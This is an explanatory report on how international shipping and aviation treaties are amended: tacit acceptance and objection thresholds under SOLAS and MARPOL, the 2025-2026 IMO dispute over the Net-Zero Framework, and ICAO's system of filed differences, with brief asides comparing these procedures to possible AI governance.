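| | SOLAS, Article VIII | MARPOL, Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance needed for the vote | At least one-third of all parties | No minimum |
| Period for objections | Two years, or another period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting agree | Set by the committee, at least ten months |
| Objections that stop the change for everyone | More than one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | At least one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage |
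| Shortest time from the start of the objection period to entry into force | 18 months | 16 months |
| Other ways for one party to delay or avoid the change | A notice exempting itself for up to a year | A notice that the change needs its express approval |

"Tonnage" here means gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and each merchant ship counts towards the state whose flag it flies.

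A change takes at least 22 months under MARPOL and two years under SOLAS, including the six months of circulation before adoption. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol can take about one year. The shipping treaties are slower mainly because they give parties time to decide whether to object, which parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot do once an adjustment is adopted.

Parties can file either notice in the last row of the table after the objection period has closed, at any time before the change enters into force. A SOLAS party that needs a few more months to change its law can exempt itself for a year, and the other parties must still recognise its ships' certificates during that year. A MARPOL party can announce that it will be bound only once it says it accepts the amendment, and it has no deadline for deciding. Under the wording of Article 16, such a notice is not an objection,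 so it seems not to count towards the one-third needed to stop the amendment.

### One objection and many objections

An objection always keeps the amendment from binding the party that made it. If enough other parties also object, the amendment fails for everyone.

Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, counts over 167 parties to SOLAS and over 158 to MARPOL. Suppose SOLAS has exactly 167 parties and they adopt a rule on lifeboats. If 20 governments then object, 60 accept in writing, and 87 do nothing, the rule enters into force for the 147 parties that did not object. Under the requirement that defeated the 1960s amendments, the rule would have needed 112 acceptances, so it would not have entered into force for any party.

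Blocking the rule takes objections from one-third of the 167 parties, which rounds up to 56. If 55 governments object, the rule binds the other 112, but one more objection stops it from binding anyone, including the 111 that had not objected. MARPOL has 158 parties, so its threshold is 53.

A minority of SOLAS parties can start the process by adopting an amendment. A vote needs 56 parties present, and if only 56 attend and all of them vote, 38 votes are enough. Those 38 are less than a quarter of the parties, yet the other 129 will be bound unless they object. This is the main reason the procedure moves quickly, but it also gives governments that rarely send specialists to London grounds to distrust it.

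Four of the 167 governments could together have enough tonnage to block a rule that all the others wanted. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries, with recent shares of roughly 17, 15 and 13 percent of the world fleet. If all three objected to the lifeboat rule, their ships would be exempt, but their combined 45 percent would not be enough to stop it. Adding Singapore's 6 or 7 percent would take them past the 50 percent threshold. These shares change from year to year.

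The threshold also prevents an amendment from entering into force if parties with half of the world's ships object to it. This partly solves the problem with opt-outs from limits on shared hazards, because the other states are not bound while so much of the fleet is exempt. Under a similar rule weighted by computing power, a country with more than half of the world's AI computing capacity could veto an amendment alone.

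However, tonnage is a strange measure of a country's stake in shipping, because many shipowners register their vessels in countries where they don't live or do business. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but Abashidze notes that no treaty effectively defines one. In 1999 and 2014, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to treat a weak link as grounds for denying a ship's nationality. Owners can therefore move ships, and the blocking power that goes with them, from one registry to another. A measure based on computing power might have the same weakness if companies could choose which country their data centres counted towards.

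### Changes that still need explicit acceptance

Two-thirds of the parties must explicitly accept any change to the articles of SOLAS, which include the amendment procedure itself, or to Chapter I of its annex, which contains the general rules on surveys and certificates. The change binds only the parties that accept it. Changes to MARPOL's articles, and to its protocol on settling disputes by arbitration, also need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which must together have at least half of world tonnage.

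Adding a new annex to MARPOL also takes explicit acceptance, much as adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment. For example, governments adopted MARPOL's sixth annex, on air pollution from ships, through a separate protocol in September 1997, but it did not enter into force until May 2005. Since then, the parties have been able to tighten it by tacit acceptance in less than a year and a half.

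An amendment to an existing MARPOL annex is subject to tacit acceptance unless the committee decides, when adopting it, to require explicit acceptance. If 158 parties adopted a change and 70 of them never responded, it would take effect under tacit acceptance but fall short of the 106 acceptances required under explicit acceptance. Opponents who can't win the vote on the text may therefore still be able to defeat it by persuading the committee to choose the explicit procedure. Changes to the annexes' appendices, which contain material such as standard forms, always follow the tacit procedure.

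The 1992 protocol on civil liability for oil spills caps the compensation that a shipowner must pay. Parties can raise that cap by tacit acceptance even though it is in the main text, and the change binds every party that does not leave the treaty. Marciniak records that the parties have used the procedure once, in 2000. It has stronger safeguards than SOLAS or MARPOL, since one-quarter of the states can block a change, and the process normally takes 18 months for acceptance and another 18 before entry into force. This suggests that governments will accept binding changes to a number without an opt-out if the changes come slowly and a smaller minority can block them. A single use is weak evidence, though, and the cap concerns money owed after an accident, which is easier to insure against than a limit on what an industry may do.

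### How quickly the rules have changed

By 2022, parties had adopted 181 amendments to SOLAS and 85 to MARPOL, according to Marciniak's count from IMO's records. SOLAS 1974 was first amended in 1981, so it averaged more than four amendments a year. IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

Most of these amendments attract no public attention. One changed an appendix to MARPOL's annex on garbage. The committee set 1 February 2005 as the date it would count as accepted, and the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, an entry in a treaty database, records that IMO did not receive enough objections to stop it. It entered into force that August. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* describes the latest batch, which includes training for seafarers on preventing and responding to violence and harassment.

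But parties have also used tacit acceptance for changes that cost shipowners a great deal:

| Change | Adopted | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL: faster phase-out of single-hull oil tankers | April 2001 | September 2002 | 16 months |
| SOLAS: security rules for ships and ports | December 2002 | July 2004 | Over 18 months |
| MARPOL: a second acceleration of the tanker phase-out | December 2003 | April 2005 | 16 months |
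| MARPOL: energy-efficiency standards for ships | July 2011 | January 2013 | Over 17 months |

The security rules followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They required ships and ports to assess their vulnerability, write security plans and appoint officers to carry them out. Governments adopted the rules at a special conference. Article VIII allows such a conference to use the same tacit procedure as the committee. The rules became binding less than three years after the attacks.

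Single-hull tankers have only one layer of steel between their cargo and the sea. Governments agreed in 1992 to replace them gradually. They brought the dates forward after the *Erika* sank and spilled oil off France in 1999, and again after the *Prestige* did the same off Spain in 2002. The second change moved the final date for most of these tankers from 2015 to 2010. Both changes entered into force 16 months after adoption, the shortest time that Article 16 allows.

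These tanker rules were unusual because they applied to ships already in service. Under both treaties, an amendment about a ship's structure applies only to new ships unless it expressly provides otherwise. Merchant ships often sail for 25 years or more, so a structural rule can be in force for decades before the whole fleet complies. Exempting existing ships probably makes shipowners and their governments less likely to object, but it also means that the hazard declines only gradually after the rule enters into force.

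A disaster preceded three of the four changes in the table, so these timings don't prove that the procedure made governments willing to act. After the *Prestige* disaster, the European Union closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil before the second MARPOL change was adopted, so governments would have gained little by objecting to the change. The procedure let governments act on the agreement that the disasters had produced, without the slow ratification that had stalled agreed changes in the 1960s.

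The energy-efficiency standards are a better test, because no accident had forced the issue and governments disagreed. IMO committees normally decide by consensus, but in July 2011 the parties to MARPOL's air pollution annex voted for the standards by 49 to 5, with two abstentions. The opponents, including Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia, argued partly that developing countries should not have the same climate obligations as rich ones. The standards set a minimum efficiency for new ships, which tightens in stages.

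The five opponents made up far less than a third of the parties and held far less than half of the tonnage, so the standards entered into force on schedule. Marciniak lists a statement by Brazil on these amendments alongside American notices that an amendment would need express US approval. Outvoted states could still legally opt out, but only a few governments thought it worth doing. The same annex later became the subject of a much larger dispute over a carbon price for shipping.

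### How often states object

Marciniak examined the statements that governments have filed with IMO and found that they seldom use any of the exits. He considers an objection by one-third of the parties very unlikely and says it has not happened. He does not report what share of amendments has drawn at least one objection.

Most objections are about timing. Finland objects regularly because its constitutional procedures take longer than the objection period, and it withdraws each objection once they are complete. Norway has done the same a few times. The United States occasionally gives notice that an amendment will need its express approval, as it did for MARPOL amendments of 1992 and 2004. Objections to the substance of a rule are very rare. Marciniak's examples are statements by Malta on a 2004 change to the search and rescue treaty and by Tunisia on a 1993 change to the rules for preventing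 collisions.

Costa Rica went further than any of these when it joined several IMO treaties, declaring that every future amendment would need its express consent. If many parties did the same, the treaties would return to the express-acceptance rule that failed in the 1960s.

The small number of objections is weak evidence that governments agree with nearly everything the committees adopt. According to Marciniak, Poland for a long time put no such amendments through its domestic treaty procedure, so its silence shows only that its government had not formally decided to object. Abashidze reports the criticism that states with small administrations struggle to keep track of amendments and may become bound by one against their interests because they missed the deadline to object. Brazil told IMO of difficulties in carrying out the first SOLAS amendments of 1981, and Colombia did the same in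 1986 for changes to MARPOL.

A government that doesn't notice it has become bound by an amendment can unintentionally fail to comply. The amendment may require a new law, new equipment or trained inspectors, none of which the tacit procedure provides. Abashidze describes one response by IMO's members, who set up audits of how each state carries out its obligations. The audits were voluntary at first and became compulsory in January 2016.

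### Why an objection rarely frees a ship

A government that objects to an amendment is not legally required to apply it to its own ships. But those ships still have to visit other countries' ports, and the objection does not bind the authorities there.

Under the law of the sea, the flag state has the main responsibility for a ship. It inspects the vessel, or has a private company do so, and issues certificates that other countries normally accept. IMO can't enforce anything. But officials in a port may inspect the ship rather than rely on its certificate if they have "clear grounds for believing" that the two don't match. If they don't, SOLAS requires the officials to keep the ship in port until it can sail without danger to the people on board. Countries in the same region coordinate these inspections, as most European coastal states do under the Paris Memorandum.

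Both treaties limit what a ship can gain from its government's objection. Under Article VIII of SOLAS, parties that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objecting state's certificates on matters the amendment covers. Under MARPOL, a party that declines an amendment to an annex is treated as a non-party for that amendment, and another article requires parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Together, these rules mean that a port applies the amendment to the objector's ships anyway. SOLAS only permits port states to disregard the certificate, whereas MARPOL requires equal treatment.

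For example, SOLAS has banned fire-extinguishing media containing PFOS, a long-lasting toxic chemical, since 1 January 2026, according to *Upcoming IMO requirements entering into force in 2026* (2025), a bulletin from the Polish ship-inspection company Polski Rejestr Statków. Existing ships must comply by their first survey on or after that date. Suppose a flag state had objected to the ban and one of its ships arrived in Rotterdam with the old foam on board. The ship would not have broken its own country's law. But the Netherlands would not have to accept its fire-safety certificate on this point, and the ship might face an inspection, a delay or an order to replace the foam. An owner who trades with many countries would find it cheaper to replace the foam beforehand.

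The flag state would gain little from its objection either. Registries compete for ships, and owners avoid a flag that brings extra inspections. The largest registries have the most power to block an amendment, but also the most customers to lose if they only exempt themselves. Marciniak, citing earlier legal work, also notes that the main drawback of opting out may be how other countries' maritime authorities treat the objector's ships.

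The law of the sea may also constrain states that object to an amendment. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to follow "generally accepted" international rules on safety and pollution, usually without naming them. Marciniak cites a count of more than 35 such provisions and explains that their content develops as IMO's standards change. Abashidze thinks that SOLAS and MARPOL qualify as generally accepted because states with nearly all of the world's tonnage have joined them. A state that objected to a SOLAS amendment might therefore still have roughly the same duty under the 1982 convention once most other states applied the amendment. It is uncertain how far this duty extends, because it would partly defeat the right to object that SOLAS expressly grants.

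Port inspection works best for things an official can see on board, such as equipment, hull design and documents, and less well for conduct on the open sea, such as dumping waste at night. Ships that sail only between objecting countries, or only along their own country's coast, may never meet an inspector who applies the new rule. If the main trading countries objected, few ports would be left to enforce it.

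The check also depends on ships having to enter other countries' ports to do business. A company in an objecting state could train a dangerous AI system without moving anything across a border, so other governments would have leverage only if the company needed something from them, such as advanced chips or paying customers.

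## How tacit acceptance fared in the shipping carbon dispute of 2025 and 2026

Governments had amended MARPOL's annexes by tacit acceptance for decades, usually without much controversy. In October 2025, IMO's members considered adopting the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. They argued for four days, during which some governments tried to replace tacit acceptance, and then postponed the decision for a year. By early December 2026, they had still not adopted the framework.

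### What the framework would require

The framework would add a chapter to Annex VI, the part of MARPOL on air pollution. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions. Each ship would report its fuel's greenhouse gas intensity every year, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. This figure includes emissions from extracting and producing the fuel as well as burning it. According to IMO, the current average is 93.3 grams, and a fuel generally counts as "zero or near-zero" at 19 grams or less.

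Ships would have to meet two intensity targets, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten over time. A ship that missed them would have a deficit, which its owner could cover with credits from cleaner ships or by paying into a new IMO fund. The fund would reward ships that use near-zero fuels and would help developing countries adapt. IMO would review the arrangement every five years.

MARPOL had never contained anything quite like this. The shipowners' association BIMCO points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the required fuels are scarce and likely to be very expensive, and that the fund would probably collect vast sums.

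### From approval to adjournment

IMO's environment committee normally considers a MARPOL amendment twice. It first approves a draft for circulation, and the parties decide at a later session whether to adopt it. In April 2025, the committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to *Countdown*, a newsletter from the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping. The plan was to adopt it in October 2025, bring it into force on 1 March 2027 and start the first reporting year in January 2028.

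The 63 votes in favor were 80 percent of those cast for or against, above the two-thirds that adoption would need. If the 24 abstainers had voted no, the share would have been 61 percent. Even at the time, BIMCO considered the support "less than impressive" because many states that had held strong views abstained.

The United States did not vote. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), it had withdrawn from the session on 9 April, urged other governments to reconsider their support and warned of "reciprocal measures". On 12 August, the US secretaries of state, commerce, energy and transportation (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues) issued a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans and said it would benefit China by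 requiring fuels that nobody could supply at scale. They wrote that they would seek other members' support against it and, if that failed, would "not hesitate to retaliate or explore remedies for our citizens".

The US government issued a second, more specific statement on 10 October. *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025) reported that the government was considering visa restrictions against countries that supported the framework. Beveridge & Diamond also list port restrictions, port fees, sanctions and other penalties, and quote the government's intention to "levy these remedies against nations that sponsor" the measure.

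The extraordinary session to adopt the framework opened in London four days later. On its last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025), by CIMAC, an association of engine makers, reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. China and India voted to adjourn. Greece and Cyprus, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. The adjournment also delayed several uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including stricter pollution rules for the north-east Atlantic.

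### The proposal to require explicit acceptance

On 15 October, the second day of the session, the United States asked the committee to make the framework subject to explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that Saudi Arabia backed the idea. The request was legally sound because Article 16 of MARPOL gives the committee this choice.

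The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance would have made a large difference. IMO counts 108 parties to Annex VI. Under tacit acceptance, the framework would take effect unless 36 parties, or parties that together have at least half of world tonnage, objected. Under explicit acceptance, it would take effect only after 72 parties that together have at least half of world tonnage accepted it. If all 49 governments that voted against adjourning were parties and accepted the framework, it would still need 23 more acceptances.

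Explicit acceptance would also have changed which parties the framework bound. Under Article 16, as reproduced in the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act*, an explicitly accepted amendment enters into force only for the parties that have declared their acceptance. With exactly 72 acceptances, the other 36 parties would not have been bound, even if none of them had objected.

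The framework's drafters had assumed tacit acceptance, which takes 16 months, and had set deadlines that began right after that. BIMCO notes that explicit acceptance might have taken much longer, so some deadlines could have passed before the framework entered into force. Nobody knew whether the requirements tied to those deadlines would then apply retroactively.

The United States argued that a slower process suited a measure on which governments were so divided, and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states led those defending the existing procedure. They said nobody had questioned it until that day, and warned that changing it could hamper later rules.

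Governments divided somewhat differently over the procedure than over the framework. Brazil had voted against the 2011 efficiency standards for ships, but now defended tacit acceptance and said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". India called the existing system crucial, then voted to adjourn two days later. According to Lloyd's List, China supported the framework on Tuesday and appeared to favour explicit acceptance on Wednesday. On Friday it voted to adjourn.

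The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said that most governments wanted to keep the existing procedure, and he referred the matter to a drafting group. BIMCO reports that the committee came close to voting on it before Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn.

Article 16 does not specify a majority for this choice. IMO's committees normally decide by simple majority, and if that rule applied, opponents would have needed half the votes to change the acceptance procedure but only a little over a third to block adoption. They may still have seen an advantage in trying to change the procedure, because a government that didn't want to vote against a climate measure could have voted for the framework and for explicit acceptance, then never accepted it.

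BIMCO stresses that the committee never decided the question and so set no precedent. Opponents can therefore make the same proposal whenever the framework or a successor comes up for adoption.

### What the 57 votes do and don't show

The framework's opponents needed a simple majority to adjourn, while its supporters needed two-thirds to adopt it. Of the 106 votes cast, 49 (46 percent) were against adjourning. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes.

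However, the two votes are not strictly comparable:

| | Approval, April 2025 | Adjournment, October 2025 | Adoption (no vote held) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a yes vote | Sends the draft forward for adoption | Stops the session for a year | Adopts the framework |
| Who could take part | 118 IMO members with voting rights | At least 127 delegations | Parties to Annex VI only (108) |
| Share of votes needed | More than half | More than half | Two-thirds |
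| Votes for and against | 63 to 16 | 57 to 49 | None |
| Abstentions | 24 | 21 | None |

At least 19 of the 127 delegations that voted or abstained in October can't have been parties to Annex VI, so they would have had no vote on adoption. The October vote was also on whether to adjourn, rather than whether to adopt the framework. A government might have voted to adjourn in the hope of a better text, yet still have supported the framework if the alternative was no agreement. Another might have voted to continue so that it could help defeat the framework that day.

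Adoption was possible but would still have been difficult, since almost every uncertainty had to turn out in the supporters' favour. If all 49 governments that wanted to continue had been eligible to vote on adoption and had voted yes, but nobody had joined them, the framework would have passed only with 24 or fewer votes against. At least 33 of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn would then have had to abstain or be ineligible. If all 21 abstainers had also been eligible and voted yes, the framework could have survived up to 35 votes against.

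### Negotiations in 2026

The dispute continued during the year's delay. On 16 March 2026, the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, as National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. The United States wanted rules that did not restrict any type of fuel, including conventional oil. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and several other oil producers called for a framework based on consensus and without punitive measures.

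The committee's regular session, from 27 April to 1 May, went better for the framework's supporters. Researchers at University College London counted 59 countries that backed it as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it, according to *MEPC 84*, by the marine fuel news service Ship & Bunker. They found that five countries had switched back to supporting the framework and ten had moved from abstention to support, while only two had moved the other way. These figures come from speeches rather than votes, and the 59 supporters made up only 54 percent of the 110 countries counted.

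The committee kept the framework as its main negotiating text but let governments submit alternatives. Both sides claimed success. The US State Department announcement *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) said that American diplomats had forced the IMO to negotiate on proposals without a carbon tax. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) contrasts this with the view of other delegations, which still treated the framework as the central text.

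A working group met in early September. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that observers thought at least two-thirds of states now supported a central system that collects payments and rewards early adopters of cleaner fuels. However, it is easier to support a general approach than to vote for a finished text, and governments put off several difficult issues. They met again from 23 to 27 November but did not agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that most of the states that spoke still supported the original design, although more now wanted to let shipowners pay directly for projects instead of paying into a fund.

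Several delegations also argued in November that Annex VI can't contain mandatory contributions. Article 16 gives this argument some support, since it requires an amendment to an annex to "relate to the substance" of that annex. But BIMCO reports that IMO's legal division had earlier advised that MARPOL could include an economic measure if the parties decided to include one.

If the objection about scope succeeded, governments would have to drop the payments or put them in a new annex or a separate treaty. A new annex needs explicit acceptance, so the objection could lead to much the same result as the American proposal of October 2025, without the committee voting to give up tacit acceptance.

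### The position in December 2026

The committee's next session opened on 30 November 2026. IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session and possibly adopting the framework, but on the opening morning it gave that day to the regular committee. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) concluded that governments could at most agree in principle, produce a revised text or set a plan for further work. *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the United States still opposed mandatory carbon pricing and that 107 shipping organisations had asked for a practical alternative that drew on the competing proposals.

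By 3 December, governments were preparing to continue in 2027 with a revised proposal. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that this proposal would reopen the fuel targets and change the two-tier structure. Vanuatu's delegate accused an "oil mafia" of obstructing the measures. The closing plenary on 4 December still had to approve the committee's report and decide whether to reconvene the adjourned session in 2027 or take another legal route, according to Blueconomy's *Decarbonizzazione dello shipping, Vanuatu accusa la «mafia del petrolio»* (2026).

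Even a quick compromise would now take a long time to become binding. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) quotes IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, as saying that substantive changes "have to be recirculated for six months before adoption". If governments had agreed on a text in early December and circulated it at once, they could have adopted it in June 2027, and it could have entered into force in October 2028. Since they were still negotiating, observers expected entry into force in 2029 at the earliest, about two years later than originally planned. The waiting period protects governments from surprises, but a substantive late concession to win over opponents adds another six months. Dominguez said he wanted to avoid another divisive vote.

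### Did the procedure fail?

The procedure may have failed because a great power opposed a costly rule. Beveridge & Diamond took this view in its headline that the IMO "Bows to U.S. Opposition". The timing fits. In April 2025, 63 governments voted for the framework, but only 49 voted to continue in October, after two rounds of American threats. The threats don't explain all of the opposition, though. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had their own reasons to resist, and many governments had already abstained in April. Nobody has shown how many governments changed their vote because of American pressure and how many because they expected the measure to be expensive.

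Another interpretation is that the procedure worked as a check. MARPOL requires a two-thirds majority so that a narrow majority can't impose an obligation on everyone, and in October 2025 the framework probably lacked that support. Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, writes that no winning majority for or against adoption had emerged. This reading has a weakness too, because the adjournment prevented the vote that would have measured support. A vote held under threat of visa restrictions and port fees also reflects fear of retaliation, not just opinions about the rule.

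The two interpretations are compatible. American pressure probably reduced support for the framework, and the two-thirds rule would then have blocked it if too few governments supported it, whatever their reasons. Tacit acceptance itself did not fail under either interpretation, because it applies only after adoption and governments never adopted the framework.

The dispute shows how tacit acceptance can change when governments fight over a rule. Adoption nearly settles whether a rule will take effect, so opponents have a strong reason to act earlier. Here they tried to delay adoption, change the acceptance procedure and narrow what the annex could cover. The efficiency standards of 2011 became binding despite five votes against, which suggests that the procedure can overcome a few opponents but can't make up for the lack of a two-thirds majority. One dispute over an unusually expensive measure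 can't show how often tacit acceptance changes in this way.

Adoption might not have ended the dispute either. The State Department named Liberia and Panama among the governments that backed examining other proposals in 2026. These two countries' registries hold roughly 32 percent of world tonnage. If both had objected after adoption, objections from parties with another 18 percent would have blocked the framework for everyone.

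## How aviation states file differences from international standards

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, has 193 parties. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, to write common technical standards for international flight. A new standard takes effect for every party at once, but any party may keep different rules if it notifies ICAO of how they differ from the standard. This notice is called a filed difference. A government that dislikes a proposed standard therefore has less reason to fight its adoption than the opponents of the shipping levy had.

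A state can easily file a difference, but other countries may refuse its aircraft and pilots if they fall below the standard. Many governments also depart from standards without telling anyone.

### From 24 votes to a rule for 193 states

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits each party to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. The word "practicable" implies that complete uniformity is unlikely. The same article requires ICAO to adopt standards and keep them up to date.

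Article 54 gives this job to the ICAO Council. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020) describes the ICAO Council as a permanent body of 36 states, elected every three years by the ICAO Assembly. The ICAO Council publishes its standards as annexes to the Convention, and states don't have to ratify them.

Under Article 90, the Council can adopt or amend an annex only by a vote of two-thirds of all its members. At least 24 of the 36 must vote in favour, so 13 members can block a standard by voting against it or abstaining. After adopting a text, the Council sends it to all 193 parties. The text takes effect after three months, or a longer period if the Council chooses one, unless a majority of the parties register their disapproval.

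A standard adopted by 24 Council members, who make up 12 percent of the 193 member states, takes effect for everyone even if 96 states disapprove and the rest do nothing. Blocking it requires a majority, or 97 states. Under the one-third rule in the shipping treaties, 65 objections would be enough. It seems that a majority of states has never disapproved an aviation standard.

Consultation makes the procedure less abrupt than this arithmetic suggests. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 Council paper, describes the usual practice. States get at least three months to comment on a draft, unless the Council considers the matter urgent, and a full three months to disapprove of the adopted text. The Council should not amend the same annex more than once in a calendar year.

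Changing the Convention itself is much slower. In 2016 the Assembly adopted an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40. The amendment needs 128 ratifications to take effect, and in 2025 states were still electing a Council of 36.

Article 38 lets a state opt out of a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately. If the Council amends a standard, a state that won't change its own rules to match has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to report this or say what it plans to do. The Council must then immediately tell all other states about the difference.

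The state decides for itself whether compliance is impracticable and needs nobody's approval to file a difference, whereas an exemption under the Montreal Protocol must be granted by the other parties. Filing a difference is also separate from registering disapproval under Article 90. A state whose disapproval failed to block a standard can still file a difference, and so can a state that voted for the standard.

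The 60 days would run out before the three months allowed for disapproval, so a state would have to report a difference from an amendment that might never take effect. In practice, ICAO accepts later notices. For example, the Council adopted the amendments covered by the European Commission's proposal in early 2020, and that October the Commission was still working out which differences EU governments should notify.

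### What counts as a difference

The annexes contain both standards and recommended practices. ICAO defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity and to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a recommended practice is only "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Article 38 applies only to standards, although ICAO urges states to report departures from recommended practices too.

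ICAO's *Note on the Notification of Differences and Form of Notification* asks states to put each difference in one of three categories. The invented examples below assume a standard under which older airline pilots need a medical examination every six months.

| Category | The national rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is stricter than the standard, or adds an obligation the standard lacks | An examination every four months |
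| B | Achieves the same aim by other means | Continuous health monitoring that detects the same conditions |
| C | Is less protective, or does not exist | An examination once a year |

A filing also identifies the exact paragraph of the annex, describes the difference and its effect, explains the reasons for it, and gives any date by which the state plans to comply. States should not report rules that differ from the standard only in wording. According to the note, some earlier filings on aircraft operations were "too extensive" because they included such rules.

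Many differences are temporary. One of the 2020 amendments concerned the instructors who supervise trainee air traffic controllers. The European Commission did not object to it, but EU law would not match it until 2020 or 2021, so governments needed to file a difference in the meantime.

Other differences are meant to last. When an airline in one country operates an aircraft registered in another, the two governments can agree to transfer some of the duties of overseeing it. A new standard required aircraft covered by such an agreement to carry a certified summary of it on board. The Commission thought this would create paperwork to solve a problem that had nothing to do with safety, and said the EU's system already met the standard's aim. It had no plans to change EU law and recommended filing a difference.

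Governments also file differences because the Council sets dates they can't meet. The United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a 2022 paper to ICAO's Assembly, argues that some recent deadlines were unachievable worldwide from the outset. Its examples include the deadlines for equipment that automatically tracks aircraft in distress and for cockpit voice recorders that store 25 hours of sound. Manufacturers have to develop such equipment before airlines can install it. Once the Council has published a date, only another amendment can change it. The United States suggested introducing some complicated requirements as recommended practices first and turning them into standards later.

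The right to file differences may contribute to this problem. A Council member that doubts its airlines can meet a deadline has little reason to delay the vote if it can file a difference afterwards. The American paper does not make this argument and attributes the problem to poor assessments of how hard the standards would be to apply.

### Where states can't depart, or pay for it

States can't file differences from the rules of the air over the high seas. Article 12 says that the rules in force there are "those established under this Convention", meaning the standards the Council adopts in Annex 2 on matters such as right of way and cruising levels. No state governs this airspace, and aircraft approaching each other there need to follow the same rules. Twenty-four Council members can therefore make law for every aircraft over the oceans unless 97 states disapprove. Although the system is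 otherwise known for its opt-out, this is a hard majority procedure, in which a state can avoid a change only by leaving the treaty.

Over land, states can depart from most standards, but Article 33 requires other countries to recognise their airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above" ICAO's minimum standards. A country whose rules are less protective therefore loses its right to recognition for the affected certificates, while one that files a category A difference keeps it because its rules are stricter. Category B differences are harder to judge because other governments may not agree that the alternative is equally good.

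Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft or a licence holder falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must list every shortfall. The aircraft or person may then fly abroad only with the permission of each state whose territory they enter. For example, a country could license airline pilots with less flying experience than the standard requires. Those pilots could fly its domestic routes, but if one were to fly to a city beyond three other countries, the airline would need permission from four governments. A single refusal could force it to change the route or the crew.

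A state whose national rules fall below the standard loses the right to have its licences recognised, whether or not it reports the difference. But filing a category C difference gives every other country written grounds for refusing those licences, while a government that stays silent may avoid attention for years.

The Convention also confirms that each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and scheduled airlines need a state's permission to fly there. Governments can therefore stop an unsafe aircraft from arriving, whereas port officials can usually inspect a ship only after it arrives. ICAO (2022) reminded governments that they must check whether foreign airlines flying in their territory comply with ICAO standards, and act if they don't.

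### Audits, ratings and bans

Since 1999, ICAO has checked how well states supervise aviation. Its auditors use a standard list of questions; the edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A state's score is the share of applicable questions on which the auditors find its arrangements satisfactory. The world average was 68.67 percent at the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Ten years earlier it was 62.47 percent.

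Of the states that ICAO audited more than once in those ten years, 50 improved and 39 did worse the second time. ICAO partly credits the audits for the long fall in fatal accidents, but it also mentions better technology. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the audits.

If auditors find a serious problem that a state has not dealt with, ICAO identifies a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO (2025), nine of these remained unresolved at the end of 2024. They affected Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO can't ground an airline, but governments can bar one from their airspace.

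Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities on whether they meet ICAO standards for licensing crew, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. Mexico had a failing rating from May 2021 to September 2023, so Mexican airlines couldn't open new US routes during that time, although their American competitors could.

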